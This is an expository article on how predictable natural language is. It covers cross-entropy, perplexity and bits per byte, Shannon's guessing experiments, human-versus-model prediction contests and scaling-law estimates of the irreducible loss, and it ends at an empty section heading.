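# How predictable natural language is, and how prediction error falls as language models improve

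## How prediction error is measured

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers train it on large amounts of writing, adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) so that it assigns more probability to the pieces that actually came next. Predictions improve as models grow and train on more text, but there is a limit to how predictable natural language is, because writers choose among several good words and mention facts that can't be predicted from the preceding text. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published an estimate of this limit for printed English in 1951, using people as the predictors. Most current estimates use language models instead.

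### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model predicts tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which often has tens of thousands of entries. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual length of a token at around four bytes. A byte is eight bits of storage, enough for one unaccented letter. At each position, the model takes the tokens so far, called the context, and outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1.

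To score a prediction, one looks up the probability q that the model gave to the token that actually came next and takes −log q. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average cost over the N tokens of a text:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln q(token i | all tokens before i)

The unit is the nat for the natural logarithm and the bit for the base-2 logarithm. One bit equals ln 2 (about 0.693) nats. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the negative log probabilities of the tokens add up to that of the text.

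Perplexity is the same number in another form:

perplexity = exp(loss in nats)

A model with a perplexity of 9 predicts as well, on average, as one that spreads its probability evenly over nine options at every step.

Take the sentence "The cat sat down." and suppose that a model gives its five tokens these invented probabilities:

| Token | Bytes | Probability | Cost in bits | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
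| The | 3 | 1/16 | 4 | 2.77 |
| (space) cat | 4 | 1/64 | 6 | 4.16 |
| (space) sat | 4 | 1/8 | 3 | 2.08 |
| (space) down | 5 | 1/4 | 2 | 1.39 |
| . | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Total | 17 | 1/65,536 | 16 | 11.09 |

The average loss is 11.09 / 5 = 2.22 nats per token, or 3.2 bits, and the perplexity is about 9.2. More than a third of the total loss comes from "cat", the one word that could have been almost any animal or person. Loss is similarly uneven in real text, which an average does not show. When Wang and colleagues trained models to predict single bytes, many bytes had almost no loss, while the large losses clustered near the boundaries of word-like chunks.

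### Bits per byte

Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose a second tokenizer splits "cat", "sat" and "down" into two tokens each, and its model's total loss on the sentence is still 16 bits. The sentence now has eight tokens, so the loss is 2 bits per token and the perplexity is 4. This is less than half the first model's perplexity, even though both models predicted the sentence equally well.

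The usual remedy is to divide by the number of bytes, which belongs to the text and is the same for every model:

bits per byte = total cost in bits / number of bytes = loss in nats per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

The example sentence has 17 bytes in 5 tokens, or 3.4 bytes per token, so the first model scores 2.22 / (0.693 × 3.4) = 0.94 bits per byte. The second model, with 2.125 bytes per token and a loss of 1.39 nats, also scores 0.94. The correction can be large in practice. *Parameter Golf* (2026), an account of a contest for compact language models, gives about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 entries and 3.7 for one of 8,192. The contest's starting model used the smaller vocabulary and reached 1.2244 bits per byte, or 2.04 nats per token. With the larger vocabulary, the same 1.2244 bits per byte would be 3.14 nats per token.

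Some researchers report a percentage instead. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) divides the number of bits the model needs to encode a text by the text's uncompressed size, at eight bits per byte, and calls the result the compression rate. The example sentence has a compression rate of 16 / 136, or 11.8%. A rate of 10% equals 0.8 bits per byte.

Bits per byte does not work across languages, because scripts differ in how many bytes they need. A Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin letter one, so the bits for the same content are divided by a larger number in Khmer. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested this with models of ten languages, trained on translations of the same texts. Languages whose texts took more bytes tended to score lower in bits per byte (a rank correlation of −0.94), and Chinese, which is compact, always came last. Comparing the total bits for a passage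 and for its translation, without dividing by length, was fairer.

Even within one language, bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) examines untrained models, which give every entry in a vocabulary of size V the same probability. Each token then takes log₂ V bits to encode, so bits per byte is the number of tokens per byte times log₂ V. A larger vocabulary encodes the same text in fewer tokens but uses more bits for each one, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, bits per byte is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 entries. Two published tokenizers with 200,000 entries each, one of which allows longer tokens, differ by 0.88 bits per byte before any training.

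Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can have three properties at once: only the true distribution gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models get the same score. Bits per byte lacks only the third. That seems the right one to give up when studying predictability, because comparing a model with the limit requires the other two. But a small gap between two models with different tokenizers may be partly due to the tokenizers, and the score describes the model and its tokenizer together.

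### Why a predictor is also a compressor

The "bits" in these measures are real bits in a file, because a technique called arithmetic coding can turn any next-token predictor into a lossless text compressor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains it with the string AIXI, in a three-letter alphabet. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible letters in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the part from 0 to 0.45. It then divides this part using the model's predictions for the letter after A. I has a probability of 0.6, which narrows the interval to 0.09 to 0.36. After four letters, the coder writes just enough binary digits to identify a number inside the last interval, in this case 0101010. A decoder that runs the same model can repeat the divisions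 to recover the letters.

Each step multiplies the width of the interval by the probability of the token that came next. Specifying a point in an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w binary digits, so a token of probability p adds about −log₂ p bits to the file. The sentence about the cat ends in an interval of width 1/65,536 and needs about 16 bits, compared with 136 bits uncompressed. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) gives a bound of two extra bits from rounding for the entire text, however long it is. Training a model to lower its loss is therefore the same as training it to produce shorter files.

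Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte of English Wikipedia. The common compression program gzip reduced it to 32.3% of its original size. Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.9%, or 0.71 bits per byte, even though it processed the text in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes and could not use context from outside each piece. The 8.9% excludes the model, which the receiver also needs to decompress the text. Including its parameters at two bytes each raises the figure to 1,408.9%, about fourteen times the size of the original text. Measurements of predictability exclude the model's size, which is fair only if the text was not in the training data, because a model can store passages it trained on.

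Mazor and colleagues show that a compressor can also be turned into a predictor, with a loss no greater than the compressor's average file length, if the compressor preserves order. Preserving order means that texts earlier in alphabetical order get earlier codes, as they do in arithmetic coding. For compressors in general, the conversion can fail badly if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, on which much of cryptography depends). This may be why the predictors researchers have built from ordinary compression programs have been weak.

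### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Suppose that in a given context the next token has true probabilities p, meaning the proportions in which writers would continue that context, and that a model predicts q. The expected cost of the next token is −Σ p log q, summed over all possible tokens. Adding and subtracting Σ p log p gives

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p/q)

The quantity −Σ p log p is the entropy of the next token. It contains no q, so no change to the model can affect it. The quantity Σ p log (p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the true and the predicted distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the prediction equals the truth. Averaging over all contexts yields the identity that organises the whole subject:

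loss = conditional entropy + average KL divergence

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) calls the conditional entropy the irreducible loss and the average divergence the reducible loss. A better model can lower only the reducible loss.

Suppose writers continue the context "She poured herself a cup of" with "tea" half of the time, and with "coffee" and "cocoa" a quarter of the time each.

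| Predictor | tea | coffee | cocoa | Loss in bits | KL divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Prefers coffee | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Overconfident | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.34 | 1.84 |

Even the perfect predictor has an average loss of 1.5 bits, and its best guess is wrong half of the time. The overconfident predictor makes the same best guess, so it is right equally often, but it has by far the highest average loss because its loss is 6.6 bits whenever the next word is "coffee" or "cocoa".

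The true probabilities are unknown for real text, because most long contexts occur only once and the probabilities can't be estimated by counting. We can still measure a model's loss, and since the divergence cannot be negative, the expected loss of any model is an upper bound on the conditional entropy. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses trained models to provide a series of tightening upper bounds. Estimating the entropy itself requires a further assumption. A common one, adopted in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), is that the constant in a fitted curve of loss against computing power estimates the entropy.

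The entropy also depends on the context the predictor receives. Suppose that half of the texts in the example mention a teapot a few lines earlier, that the next word in those texts is always "tea", and that "coffee" and "cocoa" are equally likely in the others. A predictor that receives only the last sentence has an average loss of at least 1.5 bits. If it also receives the earlier lines, its uncertainty is 0 bits in half of the cases and 1 bit in the other half, so its minimum average loss is 0.5 bits. The irreducible loss falls by two thirds even though the writers and the sentence are the same.

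Cagnetta and colleagues write Hₙ for the conditional entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it. Hₙ falls as n grows and approaches the entropy rate as the context becomes unlimited. A model that can use 1,000 tokens therefore has a higher minimum prediction error than one that can use 100,000. The minimum also depends on the kind of text, since the writer of a legal contract has less choice than a poet. A single figure for the predictability of "English" means little without the kind of text and the context length.

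Context can also include material from outside the document. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) divides what the input lacks into information that someone could in principle supply, such as a relevant database or a user's style preferences, and matters of taste that have no settled answer. Adding a missing fact to the input lowers the conditional entropy, but enlarging the model alone does not.

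### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often tokens actually come next. For example, of all the tokens to which it gives a 70% probability, 70% come next. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a stricter definition, which applies to the full list of probabilities at once. Among all the contexts in which the model outputs the same list, the next tokens must occur in the proportions on that list.

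A predictor can be calibrated and still predict badly. For example, a predictor that ignores the context and always outputs each token's overall frequency in the language is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. If "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, it gives "the" a probability of 5% at every position, even straight after another "the". In the teapot example, a predictor that gives "tea" 50% in every text is also calibrated, but its loss is 1.5 bits, when using the earlier lines could have reduced it to 0.5.

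For a calibrated model, the reducible loss consists entirely of information that the context could reveal about the next token but the prediction leaves out. Miscalibration adds further loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this extra loss by adjusting the probabilities of trained models. Across 45 versions of publicly available models, the adjustment lowered the loss by less than 0.34%. These were base models, which are trained only to predict text and not later tuned to follow instructions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) sampled several answers to each question and found that base models are also well calibrated about the meaning of whole answers, though only on four datasets.

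The average entropy of a calibrated model's predictions equals its loss, so the model's uncertainty doesn't show how close that loss is to the lowest any model could reach. A model might give "tea" a probability of 50% because the writer could as easily have chosen another word, or because the model missed a clue in the earlier text.

### Edit distance and exact match

Two other scores compare one predicted string with the actual text, without using the probabilities. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, counted in tokens or characters, needed to turn one string into the other. Turning "The dog sat." into "The cat sat down." takes two token edits, substituting "cat" for "dog" and inserting "down". Exact match counts a prediction as right only if every token is right, so the score for this example is zero.

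## How well people predict text, from Shannon's guessing game to contests with models

The tables of English letter frequencies available to Claude Shannon covered sequences of at most three letters. They give an entropy of 4.14 bits per letter if predictions use only how common each letter is, 3.56 bits if they also use the previous letter, and about 3.3 bits if they use the previous two. Longer contexts lower the figure further, but Shannon had no tables to calculate by how much. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he therefore used a person as the predictor. English speakers know a great deal about which letters and words follow which, and his guessing game uses that knowledge to estimate entropy.

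### The guessing game

The game uses 27 symbols, the letters A to Z and the space. In its simplest form, the subject reads the text so far and makes one guess at the next letter. The experimenter then reveals the letter, and the subject guesses the one after it. In one passage of 129 letters, the subject guessed 89 correctly, or 69%. Most errors came at the start of words and syllables, where many continuations were still possible.

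In a more informative version, the subject keeps guessing until the letter is right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. In the phrase "there is no reverse on a motorcycle", one subject needed 15 guesses for the R of "reverse" and 17 for the V, but one for each of the next three letters. Over the whole passage of 102 symbols, the subject got 79 right on the first guess and 8 on the second, and needed more than five guesses only 8 times. Shannon thought these results were typical of a good subject with ordinary literary English. Subjects generally scored somewhat worse on newspapers, scientific writing and poetry.

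To measure the effect of context, Shannon took 100 passages of 15 letters each from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*. The subject guessed each passage from first letter to last, with frequency tables and a dictionary at hand. In another test, the subject knew 100 letters before guessing.

The numbers of guesses contain the same information as the text. Shannon asks the reader to imagine an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only a list that begins 1, 1, 1, 5, the twin could recover the text by taking their first guess for each of the first three characters, their fifth guess for the fourth, and so on. The text and the list therefore have the same entropy, which is easier to estimate from the list because most of the numbers are 1.

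### From guess counts to bounds

Let qᵢ be the share of letters that the subject finds on guess i. Shannon proved that the conditional entropy F lies between two sums:

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The upper bound is the entropy the guess numbers would have if they were drawn independently with the frequencies observed overall. Any pattern in their order, such as high numbers at the start of words, can only make the true entropy lower than this bound.

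For the lower bound, Shannon splits the probabilities at each position into layers. A layer of width i is an even choice among the i likeliest letters, so its entropy is log₂ i. Knowing which layer a letter came from can only reduce the uncertainty, so the average entropy of the layers cannot exceed the true entropy. The total weight of the layers of width i is i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁), which can be calculated from the guess counts alone.

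The table works through both sums for 40 letters, with shares taken from an illustration in Shannon's paper.

| Guess i | Letters found | Share qᵢ | Upper bound: −qᵢ log₂ qᵢ | Layer weight: i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) | Lower bound: weight × log₂ i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
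| 5 to 7 | 1 each | 0.025 each | 0.40 in all | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Total | 40 | 1 | 1.87 bits | 1 | 1.10 bits |

Two quite different texts could produce these counts. In one, every position has the same eight probabilities, so the entropy is 1.87 bits per letter. In the other, the letter is certain at 40% of positions and evenly split between two possibilities at 30%, among four at 10% and among eight at 20%, so the entropy is 1.10 bits. Matt Mahoney, a researcher in data compression, points out that some letters in real text are harder to guess than others, which rules out the higher figure, and that the possible letters at a position are rarely equally likely, which rules out the lower one.

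Shannon's results for the biography, in bits per letter, include the following:

| Preceding letters known | Right on first guess | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 29% | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 4 | 51% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 67% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 14 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

He calculated the first two rows from frequency tables. Each of the other rows is based on 100 letters, and the worse score with 14 letters than with 9 is sampling error. Shannon concluded from the last row that ordinary literary English has an entropy of the order of one bit per letter when the predictor knows up to 100 letters, which makes the language roughly 75% redundant. He expected that structure across paragraphs and chapters might make it even more redundant. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner and colleagues, 2025) describes him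 as having seen a plateau at around 100 letters, but Wolfgang Hilberg disputed that reading.

Apart from sampling error, the upper bound holds however badly the subject guesses. The proof of the lower bound requires a perfect guesser, who always tries the letters in order of their true probability. Shannon knew that people fall short of this, but his rough calculations indicated that the gap between the true entropy and the lower bound for a perfect guesser was more than large enough to offset their errors. He therefore felt "reasonably confident of both bounds", though he did not prove that the lower bound holds for human guessers.

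### Betting instead of guessing

Guess counts do not record how sure the subject was. A subject is nearly certain when guessing U after Q but has only a weak preference when guessing the first letter of a new sentence, yet either guess scores 1 if it is right. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, measured how sure subjects were by having them bet.

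The subject starts with one unit of capital and divides all of it among the 27 symbols. The stake on the correct symbol pays 27 for 1, and the subject loses the rest. A subject who put a share b on the correct symbol therefore ends the round with 27b times the previous capital. After n letters the capital is

S = 27ⁿ × b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ

and the entropy estimate is

log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S

Suppose that a subject puts 90%, 50% and 10% of the capital on the correct letter in three successive rounds. The capital grows to 27³ × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 886 units, and the estimate is 4.75 − 9.79/3 = 1.49 bits per letter. Substituting the first formula into the second cancels the 27s and leaves −(1/n) Σ log₂ b, which is the loss used to score language models. The game therefore measures a person's loss in bits per letter, and the money gives the person a reason to state honest probabilities. In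 the long run a subject does best by betting in proportion to the true probabilities. The estimate then converges to the entropy, while any other way of betting gives a higher figure.

Suppose a subject bets on the text with certain and uncertain positions and recognises which positions are certain. The subject bets everything on one letter at each certain position and spreads the bets across letters at the uncertain ones, for a loss of 1.10 bits. Guess counts from the same subject would show only that the entropy is at most 1.87 bits.

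The results were not as far below Shannon's upper bound as this suggests. Twelve people bet on a 75-letter passage from the Jefferson biography, and their estimates ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits. Two others, who bet on 220 letters from a popular psychology book, reached 1.26 and 1.30. Tune's lecture notes *Information Theory* (2013) give 1.34 bits for the Jefferson text, and Cover and King's overall estimate was about 1.3. These texts are so short that a single strange word could noticeably shift the result. Mahoney notes that people also tend to give unlikely letters too much probability. A subject who puts 1% on each of 26 letters that have practically no chance has only 74% left for the letter that is certain, and loses 0.43 bits at a position where a perfect predictor would lose nothing.

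Betting on 27 symbols at every letter is also exhausting. When researchers later tried it online, most subjects gave up before the end. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026), the first study to apply Shannon's experiment to that language, avoids betting partly for this reason. It adds that people have no conscious access to the calculations behind their expectations, so the percentages they state may differ from the ones their brains use.

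### Larger experiments

Shannon based his published bounds on the guesses of one person, his wife Mary, according to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019). Other small experiments gave different results. A 1968 study estimated 1.63 and 1.67 bits per letter for two subjects with 100 letters of context. In a 1998 study, the upper bounds for eight people reading four books ranged from 1.62 to 3.00 bits per letter with 32 letters of context.

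Ren and colleagues repeated the guessing game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Each session allowed only as many guesses as the sentence had letters, so most people ran out before the end. The share of correct first guesses rose from below 20% with no context to nearly 80% with 100 letters, almost exactly what Shannon had found. The lowest upper bound they measured directly was 1.41 bits per letter, at the 70th letter.

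The experiment was large enough for them to test how far a small sample distorts the result. They repeatedly drew subsets of their sessions, fitted a curve to each and extended it to unlimited context. Subsets of 100 sessions gave estimates from 1.12 to 1.47 bits, averaging 1.34. Subsets of 1,000 averaged 1.41. Small samples tend to underestimate the entropy because they miss rare events that add to it, such as a letter that takes 20 guesses. Shannon had 100 observations for each context length, so his upper bound of 1.3 bits was probably somewhat too low for his own subject.

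Ren and colleagues' final estimate is lower, at 1.22 bits, because it uses only the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per letter. They argue for using the best performers because entropy concerns the best possible prediction. But choosing sessions by score also favours people who happened to get easy sentences and people who looked up the article online, which the experimenters could not prevent. The estimate of about 1.4 bits, made without this selection, seems safer for newspaper text. Both estimates depend on the fitted curve, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a curve falling to zero would also fit their data reasonably well.

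Manin (2006), in *Experiments on predictability of word in context and information rate*, had even more participants guess whole words. More than 8,000 people made almost 900,000 guesses in an online literary game in Russian. In about a third of the trials, players tried to supply a word missing from a fragment, usually of poetry. In the rest, they judged whether a word was original or chose the original from two words. Manin defined a word's unpredictability as −log₂ of the average rate of correct answers, and found that it rose linearly with word length from 5 to 14 letters. The same held for prose, where players had no clue to the missing word's length. He attributes this to languages evolving to spread information evenly, so that longer words carry proportionally more of it.

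Manin's figures do not bound the entropy of the next word. His players could read the text on both sides of the gap, which makes the task much easier. Averaging the success rates before taking the logarithm also gives too little weight to the hardest words. If half of the players guess one word correctly and 1 in 128 guess another correctly, the average success rate is 25.4%, which gives an unpredictability of 1.98 bits. Taking the logarithms first gives 1 bit and 7 bits, which average 4 bits.

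### People against language models

Human estimates were still better than those of the best text-compression models when Teahan and Cleary (1996) asked whether the gap could be closed. They noted that part of the gap came from comparing 27-symbol text with text that also had capitals and punctuation. By 2019 a neural network called Transformer-XL had reached 1.08 bits per letter on Wikipedia text reduced to Shannon's 27 symbols. That is lower than every human estimate above except Shannon's lower bound, although the texts differ and the network could use several hundred letters of context.

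In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022, revised 2024), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues ran two contests in which people and models predicted the same tokens. Both used OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. In the first, 60 people played a game on a website. They read a random segment of a page, guessed the most likely next token, saw the right answer and went on to the next. The players were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, or members of a Facebook group, and earned $30 an hour. They made 18,530 guesses. The analysis leaves out the 6.3% of cases in which the right answer was a line break or another token that players could not enter.

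The players were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, a model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, scored 56% on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth as many parameters, beat every player. Some of the models might have seen the test pages during training, but this can't explain much of the gap. On another collection, the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models' scores differed by at most 0.2 percentage points between texts from their training data and texts held back from it.

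Accuracy covers only the first choice, so the second contest estimated human perplexity. Nobody can state probabilities for the 50,000 tokens of GPT-2's vocabulary, but people can compare two. If h is a person's probability for a token, y the true next token and r(x, y) the ratio h(x)/h(y), then

h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, because the probabilities h(x) must add up to 1. Suppose that the true token is "tea", that a person considers "coffee" half as likely and "cocoa" a quarter as likely, and that nothing else is possible. The sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so the person's probability for "tea" is 57%.

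The researchers could not ask about all 50,000 alternatives, so they had GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, propose likely ones. They weighted each answer to correct for how often the model would propose that token. In each round, the player read up to 120 tokens and saw two candidates, one from the original text and one from the model. The player then chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the original. But a player who believes that GPT-2 imitates real text perfectly has no reason to prefer either candidate and should always answer 50%. The researchers therefore used a scoring rule that gives players the highest average score if they ignore where the candidates came from and report how likely each is as a continuation.

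Fifty-four people made 1,640 comparisons, covering 120 positions in the text. Their estimated perplexity was higher than that of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. This result is weaker evidence than the accuracy score, because the calculation assumes that all people assign the same probabilities, and 120 positions are few for a quantity that varies so much from token to token. With about ten alternatives per position, the method also tends to underestimate the players' loss, which favours them. Other features put them at a disadvantage, since some found the scoring hard to understand and none could answer below 1%, even for an absurd candidate. Rounding the models' answers more coarsely raised the models' perplexity sharply, so a good part of the human disadvantage may come from imprecise probabilities rather than ignorance of what comes next.

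### Objections to the contest

Critics pointed out that the players were beginners. People call a Go program superhuman when it beats professionals who have trained for years, and nobody has trained for years to predict tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues reply that practice made little difference. Seven players each guessed more than 500 tokens, over roughly five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. They accept that some people may beat GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but think even the best are very unlikely to beat much larger models. Five hours is too short to show where human skill would level off, but a trained player would have to nearly double the average score to match GPT-3, and later models predict text better still.

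The objection to tokens is stronger. People do not know where a tokenizer cuts words, so a player who has the right word in mind can still enter the wrong piece of it. The website blocked strings that were not tokens, which helped only partly. When the researchers kept only the tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap in accuracy shrank considerably. They are unsure why, because the filter also removes many rare names, which models predict better because their training text is so broad. The perplexity comparison came out the same with whole-word tokens alone. A 2022 neuroscience experiment by Goldstein and colleagues also found a smaller gap in accuracy, with a group of 50 people predicting 28% of the words in a podcast and GPT-2 predicting 36%. Awkward tokens therefore seem to explain only part of the models' lead.

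A different criticism is that the contest should test writing, which people do well, instead of token prediction. On this view, a fairer threshold would be the point at which a judge can no longer distinguish a long generated text from a real one, and GPT-2 small falls far short of it. The researchers answered that they wanted to compare people and models on the task for which developers train the models, and that writing well and predicting well are different abilities. A writer needs only one good continuation, but a predictor needs to know all the plausible continuations and how often each occurs, including spelling habits, stock phrases and obscure names that have no bearing on whether a text makes sense. Another defender of the contest argued that if the standard is the text people produce, people are perfect by definition and no model could ever surpass them.

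In 2017, Shen and colleagues tried to derive a human perplexity from people's ratings of how human various sentences seemed. They fitted a curve relating ratings to perplexity for the weak models of the time, then extended it to the rating of real sentences, which gave a perplexity of 12. A 2020 presentation compared this with 20.5 for GPT-3 as evidence that people were ahead. Shlegeris and colleagues reject the figure because the curve extends so far beyond the data. The figure also describes how low a model's perplexity must be for it to sound human, rather than how well a person predicts text.

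### Predictions people make while reading

Some critics doubted that a guess typed into a website reflects how well the brain predicts. Readers constantly predict words without being aware of it, and these predictions might be better than the ones they can report. Psychologists study the unconscious predictions through reading times, because people take longer to read words they did not expect.

As early language models improved, their predictions became a better guide to people's reading times. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that beyond a certain accuracy the relationship reverses, and further improvement makes the fit to human data worse. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) cites several studies with the same finding, and adds that models of all sizes fail to reproduce how much readers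 slow down at sentences that mislead them about their grammar. If readers' silent predictions were as accurate as those of the best models, the fit should have kept improving, so they are probably also less accurate than a large model's. This evidence is indirect, since reading times depend on memory and eye movements as well as on prediction.

The older way to measure what readers expect is the cloze task, in which many people complete the same unfinished sentence. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who give it. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares a large set of cloze probabilities with the probabilities assigned by Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes. A version with 2.8 billion parameters matched the cloze probabilities best. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) examines why model probabilities predict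 reading effort better than cloze probabilities do.

One reason is that cloze answers provide little information about unlikely words. In an example from *Learning to vary* (2025), 39 people continued "There are now rumblings that", and only six gave the most common answer, "are". Answers from a group that small can't be used to distinguish a word with a probability of 1 in 100 from one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, because usually nobody gives either. If the text continues with a word that nobody gave, that word's cloze probability is zero and its loss is infinite. Computing a finite loss from cloze answers therefore requires a further assumption about the missing words.

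### Human scores as evidence about the limit

Like a model's loss, a human score from a large enough sample is an upper bound on the entropy of that kind of text with that much context. When a model predicts the same text with a lower loss, it gives a tighter bound, and the human score no longer helps narrow down the entropy. Human experiments still have one advantage, because a model's score also depends on its training texts, which may represent a language poorly. *Entropy of Ukrainian* gives this as a reason for running them.

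Experiments with human guessers cannot give a lower bound on the entropy of text. Suppose the text consists of the digits of pi and the subject does not recognise them. The subject is then equally likely to find the right digit on any guess from the first to the tenth, and Shannon's formulas give 3.32 bits per digit as both the lower and the upper bound. The true entropy is zero, because a short program can calculate every digit. English contains milder cases, such as quotations and standard legal clauses, which are nearly certain only to a predictor that already knows them. Ren and colleagues accordingly describe Shannon's lower formula as a lower bound on the upper bound, not on the entropy itself. A model that predicted the Jefferson biography at 0.5 bits per letter without having seen it before would not contradict Shannon's experiment.

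## Estimating the lowest reachable loss from scaling laws

An upper bound on the entropy doesn't show how much lower a better predictor's loss could go, so researchers estimate this by extrapolation. They train a series of models of increasing size and fit a curve to the losses, using a formula called a scaling law. The formula's constant term, called the fitted floor, is the loss that the curve approaches as the models grow without limit.

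### Power laws without a floor

The first widely used scaling laws had no constant term. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary, and the training sets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When only the model's size limited performance, the loss in nats per token followed

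L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95, however large the model already is. The corresponding laws for the amount of data and for computing power have exponents of 0.095 and 0.050.

The formula gives a loss of 2.30 nats for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.41 nats for one with a trillion, and it approaches zero as models grow. The actual loss cannot approach zero if the text has any inherent uncertainty. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the power law even in their largest models, but noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero.

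### Adding a constant

Later in 2020, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* added the missing constant:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x is the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Interpreting L∞ as the entropy of the data assumes that a model with unlimited size, data and computing power would predict the true probabilities. The paper subtracted a fitted constant from the loss for images, video and several other kinds of data, but showed only the full loss for language.

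*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's model Chinchilla, gave language a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss with unlimited parameters and data, A / N^α is the extra loss from a finite model, and B / D^β is the extra loss from finite data. The researchers fitted the five constants by minimising the differences between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses, with a penalty that limits the influence of outliers. They obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

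Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is

1.69 + 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

E makes up 87% of this total, so according to the formula, an infinitely large model trained on infinite data would lower the loss by only 13%, reducing perplexity from 6.9 to 5.4.

The exponents of 0.34 and 0.076 for model size look contradictory, but they describe almost the same curve. If a loss consists of a constant and a falling part, only the falling part shrinks as the model grows, so the total falls more slowly. Over a short range, the total resembles a power law with the exponent

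α × (L − E) / L

With Chinchilla's constants and unlimited data, a model with 400 million parameters has a loss of 2.17 nats, of which 0.48 nats (22%) are reducible. If the irreducible part is ignored, the exponent at this size appears to be 0.34 × 0.22, or about 0.076, the value Kaplan and colleagues found. Their models were small enough that the irreducible loss was easy to miss.

Converting E to bits per byte requires knowing the average token length in bytes. At four bytes per token, 1.69 nats per token is 1.69 / (0.693 × 4) = 0.61 bits per byte. The result is 0.70 at 3.5 bytes per token and 0.54 at 4.5. This uncertainty from token length is larger than Chinchilla's reducible loss, about 0.09 bits per byte at four bytes per token.

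### A corrected fit

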